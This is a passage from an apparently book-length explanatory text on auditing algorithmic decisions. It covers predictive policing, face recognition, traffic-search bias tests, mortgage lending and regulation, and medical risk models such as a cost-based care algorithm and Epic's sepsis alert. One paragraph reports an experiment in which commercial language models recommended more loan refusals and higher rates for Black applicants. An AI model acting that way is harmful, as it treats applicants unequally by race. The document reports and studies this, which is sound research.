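The department planned to list the top 20 people in each district and everyone above a certain score, but staff at headquarters reviewed the names and left out some high scorers. These omissions let the researchers compare people on the list with similar people who weren't. They found no significant difference in the risk of being shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had started months earlier.

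Headquarters gave commanders little guidance. In 7 of the 22 districts, officers were assigned to contact people on the list. In another 10, they were told to contact anyone on the list they noticed, and the other 5 combined the two approaches. More than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings didn't mention the list. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded police contact, but nobody had worked out how these contacts would prevent shootings.

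The only significant difference in gun violence outcomes was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Extra police contacts didn't explain the increase. Police told the researchers that officers looked for suspects on the list after a shooting, so people selected because they might be killed became leads in criminal investigations. This may have helped solve shootings. However, the 2.88 figure is based on only nine arrested people from the list. Dates were missing for four of those cases, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the list led to more shootings, though they found no convincing evidence that it did.

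According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood of RAND blamed implementation more than the idea of predictive policing. The police replied that the programme had since "evolved greatly". The model changed, and its developers later said that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people had been involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

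The inspector general found faults at every stage of the later programme. By 2018, nearly 400,000 people had a score because police had arrested them at least once in a four-year period, including people arrested for minor offences and never convicted. People who had been shot but not arrested had no score, because the department did not give victims identification numbers. The scores were not updated for almost two and a half years. In one version, 16% of people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one commander thought about 95% were members or associates. Officers put scores in arrest reports, and the department sometimes sent them to prosecutors. A better model would not have corrected the commander's mistake or kept the scores from prosecutors. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

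### Faces, watchlists and cameras

Live face-recognition systems compare the faces of people who pass a camera with photographs on a watchlist. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 50,000 people a day, and the system wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of them to somebody on the list, producing five false alerts a day. If two real fugitives also pass and the system recognises both, five of the seven alerts are wrong. Those five are match errors, which are the model errors in this example.

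The police can change the number of false alerts without changing the algorithm. If they double the length of the watchlist, the system compares each passer-by with twice as many faces, and false alerts rise to roughly ten. The list can also cause harm when the match is correct. If a court has cancelled a woman's warrant but her photograph is still on the list, even a system that makes no matching errors will flag her whenever she passes the camera.

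Camera placement affects who is wrongly flagged. If the police move the cameras to a district where 80% of passers-by belong to a minority, about 80% of the false alerts will involve members of that group, even if the system is equally accurate for everyone. If the system is also twice as likely to mismatch them as other people, their share rises to 89%. The consequences of a false alert then depend on the officers. A man whose identity they check on the spot loses a few minutes, while one they arrest because of the alert may spend a night in a cell.

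There is evidence that match errors affect some populations more than others. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes audits of commercial face-analysis services in India, which found that the services performed much worse on Indian faces than on Western benchmarks. A police force can use such tests to decide whether to buy a system, but not to predict how officers will use it.

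Buenos Aires police could legally use the city's face-recognition system only to search for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations challenged the system in court, and the main finding of court-ordered technical examinations in 2022 was that users had run queries on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. The challenge ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. More accurate matching would have made the intrusion worse for the people who weren't on the list. Accuracy tests can't detect this misuse, but an auditor can by comparing the names in the query records with the legal list.

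### The threshold test

Officers still decide whom to stop and search when a model directs where they patrol. The outcome test can misjudge the standard they apply, so *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) developed the threshold test to estimate that standard directly.

The test assumes that an officer estimates each driver's probability of carrying contraband, p, and searches if p is above a threshold, t. A lower threshold for one group means officers search its members on weaker evidence. Police records contain neither p nor t, so the test infers them from the share of drivers whom officers search and the share of searches that find contraband.

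Search rates and the share of searches that find contraband aren't enough on their own to show which group police discriminate against. Simoiu and colleagues give an invented example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers could produce these figures by searching red drivers who seem at least 30% likely to carry contraband and blue drivers who seem at least 35% likely, which would discriminate against red drivers. They could also produce them with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against blue drivers, if the blue drivers' probabilities of carrying contraband were more spread out than in the first case.

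To choose between such explanations, the test compares many police departments. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 400 combinations. Each has three unknowns (the average probability, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates, for a total of 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread in each combination each come from one effect for the group and one for the department, while the threshold can vary freely.

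They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test points to bias against white drivers. The threshold test points to bias against Black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and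 colleagues suggest that officers more often saw suspected contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers. Those searches usually succeeded, which raised the average success rate for Black drivers.

The estimates changed little when the researchers simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random. Variation connected with race is a bigger problem. If officers search more readily at night, when they also stop more Black drivers, the test could show a lower threshold for Black drivers even though officers apply the same threshold to everyone stopped at the same hour. The estimates also depend on the assumption about group and department effects. If one city's Black drivers differ from its white drivers in a way that is unusual for the state, the city's estimated thresholds may be wrong.

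### When the stop itself may be biased

All these figures describe people whom police have already stopped. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that bias in whom police stop can hide bias in how they treat people after the stop.

Suppose officers encounter 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians who behave alike. In each group, 100 people do something that looks serious and another 100 do something trivial. Officers stop everyone whose behaviour looks serious, but stop people for trivial behaviour only if they are Black. They use force against 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people stopped for behaviour that looks serious. They also use force against 10 of the Black people stopped for trivial behaviour.

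The police records show force in 70 of 200 stops of Black people (35%) and 50 of 100 stops of white people (50%). The trivial stops lower the rate for Black people, which makes it look as if officers treat them more gently. Knox and colleagues show that such records can't reveal the full extent of bias without strong assumptions or outside information, such as an estimate of how many stops of Black people the police would not have made if those people had been white.

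Gaebler and colleagues (2022) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still measure bias in a second decision after a biased first one if the records let them compare similar people among those who reached the second decision. If the records in the example distinguish serious from trivial stops, an analyst can compare only the serious ones and find that police used force in 60% of those involving Black people and 50% of those involving white people. The same reasoning applies to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge people the police have already arrested.

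Gaebler and colleagues are right that the biased stops don't invalidate this comparison, but the comparison depends on officers recording their reasons for stops honestly. If they write up every trivial stop as serious, the analyst is back to comparing 35% with 50%. Even with honest records, the comparison covers only part of the harm. Officers used force against 20 more Black people than white people. Ten of those cases came from harsher treatment after serious stops, and the other ten came from stops that officers would not have made of white people. A study of how officers behave after a stop can leave out the second ten, but an audit of the total harm has to include them.

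The threshold test has the same limit. North Carolina's estimates of 7% and 15% describe the standard for searching drivers after a stop. They don't show whether officers had good reason to stop them. To test the stops, researchers need to know who was on the road. Simoiu and colleagues describe several ways to estimate this, including counting drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes and looking at stops made after dark, when officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race.

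## Where do unequal lending decisions come from?

Lending records leave out people who never applied for a loan, just as police records leave out drivers whom officers never stopped. But most US mortgage lenders must report the applications they refuse as well as those they approve, usually with the applicant's race, which gives researchers more data.

### From advertisement to interest rate

A bank may advertise its mortgages only in some neighbourhoods. This is case selection, and it can exclude people before any model has scored them. If a loan officer encourages one caller and discourages another with the same credit score, the harm comes from human follow-up.

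The applicant then sends in a formal application with payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The lender usually runs it through an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets the rules of a government-backed programme. Model error occurs here if the software misjudges the risk.

Lenders don't have to follow the software's recommendation. Many add stricter requirements, known as overlays, such as a higher minimum credit score. An overlay is a deployment choice because it moves the cut-off. An underwriter, who works separately from the loan officer, then verifies the documents and makes the final decision. Underwriters can overlook an old missed payment if the applicant explains it well, and they may believe some people's explanations more readily than others'. Finally, the lender sets the price. A loan officer may bargain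 harder with some borrowers, or the lender may choose a pricing algorithm that charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around.

### The software's recommendation and the lender's decision

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential federal records to study nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They kept ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and left out applications that borrowers withdrew or never completed. Every application had gone through one of three automated systems. Two belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments. These systems are not allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The records show both the software's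 recommendation and the lender's decision.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 703 | 738 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 43% | 42% | 40% |
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 83% | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Software recommended against the loan | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender refused the loan | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |

Lenders refused Black applicants 9.1 percentage points more often than white applicants. If every lender had followed the software, the gap would still have been 8.5 points, so taking people out of the decision would have narrowed it only slightly.

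The researchers then compared applicants who had received the same recommendation. They also adjusted for credit score, debt, income, loan size, the place and month of the application, and the lender.

| Gap in refusals compared with white applicants, in points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same recommendation from the software | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
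| Allowing for recorded finances, place, date and lender as well | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The recommendation accounts for only 4.8 of the 9.1 points because lenders often departed from it, disagreeing with the software on 8% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants. Recorded finances and the other controls account for another 2.3 points. Adding the controls in a different order would change the 4.8 and 2.3 figures, but 2.0 points would still be left. Munnell and colleagues (1996), using similarly detailed records from the early 1990s, found about 8 points left over for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall to lenders complying better with fair-lending law.

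The 7.1 points that the controls explain include the effect of overlays that lenders chose to place on recorded finances, so they aren't all due to applicants' risk. Bhutta and colleagues point out that such overlays may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the cost of a default.

### What the last two points may contain

The software uses some facts that the researchers didn't have, such as an applicant's savings. Among applicants with similar recorded finances, it recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white applicants. Since the software can't use race, the applicants must have differed in something missing from the researchers' data.

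To see whether such differences also explained lenders' decisions, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. A strict lender might demand large savings from everybody. If Black applicants have less saved on average, that lender will refuse more of them even though it holds everyone to the same standard. Consistent with this, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 at the least strict third. Strict lenders' borrowers also fell behind on payments less often, even after allowing for recorded risk, so the extra requirements seem to have detected real risk that the recorded measures missed.

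Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates how much lenders treat Black applicants differently because of race. This is plausible, but a lender that refuses more applicants has more chances to refuse them unfairly, which would also make the gap grow with strictness. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the software found almost no unrecorded difference in risk, yet their unexplained gaps also grew with strictness.

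Lenders often attributed these refusals to incomplete applications or to information they couldn't verify. The applicant may have lacked the documents, or the loan officer may have given less help gathering them. In a survey of people who did get mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. If refused applicants face the same delays, lenders would be recording loan officers' poor follow-up as the applicants' failure.

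The study also looked for discouragement before the application stage by comparing the number of credit checks with the number of formal applications, and found no consistent bias against minorities. But the credit checks were only for people who already had a mortgage, so the comparison can't show how lenders treat first-time buyers. It also misses people whose calls lenders never returned, because no credit check was run for them.

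### When a thin credit file makes a score unreliable

A credit score can be right on average for a group and still be wrong about many of its members. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this kind of model error with the credit reports of 50 million Americans. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, a problem known as selective labels. Most of them have other debts, though, so the researchers checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years.

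They judged scores by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A widely used commercial score had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else.

To test whether a better algorithm would help, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried a separate model for each group, and then gave the smaller groups more weight in training. Neither approach meaningfully changed the gap in accuracy.

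The credit files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. In a Kitagawa-style decomposition, differences in what the files contain explain about half of the gap in accuracy between minority consumers and others. The other half is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson say a first default may be harder to predict for people with unstable incomes, but the evidence is only suggestive.

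Their model of a lender shows how noise turns into refusals. A lender that knows a score is noisy will rely less on the score and more on the average for similar applicants:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = h / (h + h₀)

Here h is 1 divided by the variance of the score's noise, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. For example, suppose two groups both average 600, a lender requires an estimate of 620, and an applicant from each group has a score of 680. In the first group, the noise varies as much as true creditworthiness does, so w is 0.5, the estimate is 640 and the lender approves the loan. In the second group, the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large, which is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants relative to others. That makes w 0.17 and the estimate 614, so the lender refuses. Real lenders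 have other information too, so the effect would be smaller. Noise can also help risky applicants, because it makes them look more like the average.

When Blattner and Nelson simulated the mortgage market with equally precise scores for every group, the gap in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been refused even though lending to them would have been efficient. The simulation changed only the precision of the scores, not each group's underlying risk of default. It also assumed that noise and creditworthiness follow bell curves, so these figures are rough.

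Noise in credit scores can perpetuate itself, because people who can't borrow don't build up the records that would make their next score more reliable. One fix is to record more kinds of payment. Fannie Mae's software now uses rent payments, which it didn't in 2018 and 2019, and this could help people who have rented for years but borrowed little.

### Does controlling for credit scores hide the harm?

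Critics of studies like the one by Bhutta and colleagues object that the credit score already reflects part of the harm. Discrimination by an employer could cause a minority applicant to miss payments, which would lower her score. And if she is as likely to repay as a white applicant but has less credit history, a lender that treats equal scores equally may still refuse her more often. The remaining 2 points include neither effect. Controlling for criminal records caused the same problem in the New York bail study.

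Bhutta and colleagues accept that these earlier harms exist. They reply that they are asking only whether lenders treat people with the same recorded risk differently because of race. To answer that, they need to control for the score. Without that control, a study mixes what lenders do with differences in the risks they see. They criticize another study's estimate of a 7-to-10-point gap in refusals for this reason.

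The reply defends the study well as a test of how lenders treat applicants. Punishing unequal treatment can't remove a gap that comes from credit files, so Bhutta and colleagues recommend measuring credit risk better and helping people improve their scores. But 2 points is not a measure of the total unfairness in mortgage lending.

Halving the 9.1 points and attributing the result to noise would also be a mistake. Blattner and Nelson combined all minority groups, used older data, and counted an application as refused if no new mortgage followed within nine months, so their refusals may include people who changed their minds.

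### Who gains from a more flexible model

Suppose a simple model gives 100 applicants the same 6% risk of default. A more flexible model gives 50 of them a 3% risk and the other 50 a 9% risk, so the average stays the same. If the lower-risk half contains 40 white and 10 Black applicants, and the higher-risk half contains 20 white and 30 Black applicants, the new model lowers the predicted risk for two-thirds of the white applicants but only a quarter of the Black ones.

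*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. This might happen because a flexible model works out people's race from other facts about them, or because it captures more complicated relations between finances and default. The second explanation accounted for most of the increase in interest-rate disparities in the paper's simulated market, so hiding race from the model more thoroughly would probably do little to prevent that increase. But according to Bhutta and colleagues, the same research suggests that better models could slightly narrow the gap in refusals. A lender could therefore approve more minority borrowers and still charge them more relative to others.

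Unequal lending decisions can also come from a language model responding directly to an applicant's race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a Lehigh University experiment in which leading commercial models of the time recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Because the applications differed only in race, the researchers could attribute the gap to the models without knowing whether anyone would have repaid. The experiment doesn't show what a lender's staff would have done with the recommendations.

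### Prices online and face to face

When a government-backed institution guarantees a mortgage, the lender bears little of the default risk, so a borrower's risk is a poor reason to charge them more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this fact to look for price discrimination in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. They found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total.

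On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the disparity was about the same at online lenders as at others. It was smaller at online lenders on FHA-insured loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer therefore reduced the disparity only on some loans. An online lender can still choose to charge more to customers who are less likely to compare offers, and that choice affects some groups more than others.

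The gap may be small for each borrower. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences in interest rates of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. They also found differences of $40 to $80 in upfront fees. In earlier work on FHA loans, Bhutta and Hizmo argued that apparent gaps in interest rates may arise because some groups more often pay an upfront fee for a lower rate.

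The evidence on approvals conflicts. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of an earlier version of the Bartlett study, reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues found a larger unexplained gap for Black applicants at online lenders (about 4 percentage points) than at other lenders (about 2). Their comparison of approvals is more convincing because their data included credit scores and the software's recommendations.

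### What lenders reward their staff for

Staff can produce a disparity by doing what their employer rewards. A lender might judge its loan examiners by how many borrowers repay their first loan on time. Suppose one applicant would repay on time and never borrow again, earning the lender £50. Another is often short of cash and would pay late, but would eventually repay that loan and several more, earning the lender £200. The examiner has a reason to choose the first applicant. If immigrants are more often short of cash, the examiner will turn away profitable immigrant customers, even without having anything against immigrants.

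In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied loan examiners at a high-cost lender in the UK. The lender assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, so the researchers could compare borderline applicants, as in the studies of lenient and strict judges. They found that the examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by long-run profit, but found no evidence of bias when they used the short-term measure by which the lender assessed its examiners.

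The lender had given the examiners the wrong measure of success, so retraining them to avoid prejudice would not address the cause. The researchers calculated that basing decisions on a model's predictions of long-run profit would have earned more and removed the bias. However, profit is the lender's goal, and a customer who repeatedly borrows at high cost may be profitable to the lender but still be worse off.

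### How US rules treat each source

US fair-lending law has distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic, whether by a prejudiced underwriter or a model that uses race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disadvantages a group without a good enough business reason. A disparate impact claim can therefore challenge deployment choices, such as an overlay or a pricing rule.

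In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act contains none of the wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow such claims under other laws. The earlier rule relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The change followed a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability and, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, took effect on July 21.

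Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages because the Supreme Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that law doesn't cover ordinary car loans or credit cards. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race still counts as intentional discrimination. Even under the old rule, a lender could have defended an overlay by showing that it reduced defaults. Strict lenders' better repayment records suggest that some overlays would have met that standard.

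The new rule also affects marketing, the first step in the chain. Lenders may not discourage people from applying on grounds such as race, but the bureau now limits this ban to statements that show an intent to discriminate. A federal appeals court upheld the broader ban in 2024, in the bureau's case against the lender Townstone Financial. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the old ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when choosing where to open branches or advertise. The center is one of two groups representing the organisations that are suing the bureau over the change. Refusal rates don't capture this harm because the people affected never apply.

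A third change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let a lender offer credit to people who would probably not qualify under its usual standards. For-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide eligibility. These programmes alter case selection or the cut-off, so a lender could have used one to compensate for unreliable scores without waiting for better credit files. In *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, Volkova (2026) reported in August that seven agencies had withdrawn guidance encouraging these programmes.

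Federal enforcement has also narrowed. The CFPB told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped too. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, but lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes them towards decisions based on race, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. Opponents of the narrower federal rule have also sued. The suit that Rouzer describes, filed on October 29 by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development group, is the second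 against that rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Regulators also decide what auditors can measure. Bhutta and colleagues could compare the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions only because lenders began reporting credit scores and those recommendations in 2018. A second CFPB rule, described by KPMG (2026), narrows a 2023 requirement to report data on small-business loans. The bureau says it wants to reduce complexity for lenders and improve data quality, but researchers will have fewer records for studying how small businesses get credit.

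## Why do medical models fail patients?

Hospitals record nearly every test, drug and diagnosis for their own use, usually with the time, whereas researchers who study lending depend on what regulators make lenders report. An auditor can therefore often trace what a medical model predicted, what staff did next and how the patient fared. But a patient's outcome also depends on the care she received, so these records are harder to learn from than they look.

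### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more primary care, to prevent medical crises. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that one health system used to choose patients for its programme. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The health system automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

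The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year, and by that measure it treated Black and white patients alike. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to an account on Longterm Wiki.

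People who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to get a diagnosis, so a count of diagnosed illnesses could understate the difference in health between Black and white patients. Clinic and laboratory measurements depend less on how often patients see a doctor. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes control alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

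The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but people on low incomes may still struggle to travel to appointments or take time off work. Distrust and discrimination may also play a part. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

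To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. Suppose a white patient just above the cut-off has two chronic illnesses and a Black patient just below it has five. The simulation gives the place to the Black patient, and continues making such swaps until the patients on either side of the cut-off are equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so about 29 of every 100 places moved from white patients to Black patients. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses instead of predicting them, so a real replacement model would probably change fewer places.

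The researchers also trained three models with the same method, changing only the outcome each predicted. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on any of the three outcomes. The models differed most in how well they identified high-cost patients. The top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending when ranked by the total-cost model and 12.1% when ranked by the chronic-condition model. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model.

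Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that these programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and don't lower total costs. If preventing those crises is the purpose, illness or avoidable cost is a better outcome to predict than total cost. Predicting total cost was standard across the industry, and there is a case for it. Costs are easy to measure, insurers already hold the data, and a health system that wants to save money might reasonably start with its most expensive patients. But a more accurate cost model would not have helped, just as a perfect predictor of overclaimed tax credits still selected Black claimants more often.

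Autor's lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), report that the manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the predicted outcome from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to Autor's account, the inputs stayed the same and only the predicted outcome changed, whereas PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that the new version used biological data instead of insurance claims.

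Some health systems still select patients by predicted cost. MedPath's trial registration *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* describes a programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, that lists the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs each month. It contacts a random 250 of them and puts the others on a waiting list for 10 months. This design can show whether the programme helps patients with the highest predicted costs, but not whether sicker patients with lower predicted costs would have benefited more.

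### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that about one in three patients who die in US hospitals had sepsis during their stay. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

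In 2021 outside researchers tested the model on hospital patients. Liu and colleagues report that it missed 67% of those with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). These rates imply that about 65 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 180 patients, including about 22 of those 65, and missed the other 43. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the cut-off, but this would add false alarms, and staff were already checking about seven for every correct alert.

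### Alerts after treatment has begun

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a nurse notices at noon that a patient is feverish and confused, and at 12:30 a doctor orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, and the model sends an alert at 12:45. At 3 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation counts the alert as a correct prediction made more than two hours in advance, although the doctor learned nothing new from it. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

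Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They took the highest score from each stay and calculated the AUC, which measures how well the scores ranked patients with sepsis above those without. They then repeated the calculation using only the earlier scores.

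| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Of the patients flagged in that row, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the share of all patients who had it (4.9%). An alert at that stage therefore gave a doctor essentially no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

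Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the model also has less data early in a stay. The signs of suspicion are imperfect too, because the most common first sign was an order for a lactate test, which doctors also use for other conditions. When Kamran and colleagues counted only orders for antibiotics or fluids as signs of suspicion, the AUC was still poor, at 0.55. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

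Patients may meet the formal definition of sepsis too late for it to be a good outcome to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met a definition that developers often use to train models. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would typically come four hours after these clinicians wanted to start antibiotics.

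### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By the company's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than before.

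False alarms are still common. With a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off, the same model would miss many more sepsis cases there.

The 60% also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

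Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers judge the model once per stay or each time it produces a score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model ran silently there, so its alerts could not have changed treatment. The researchers first used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and everyone else's highest score during the whole stay, which gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

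The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. But these hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. That may be why Wong and colleagues found better results when they judged individual scores, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute the model for a while after an alert to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced useful later alerts. If so, the muting rule would waste much of the information in the model's scores.

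### Do quick responses save lives?

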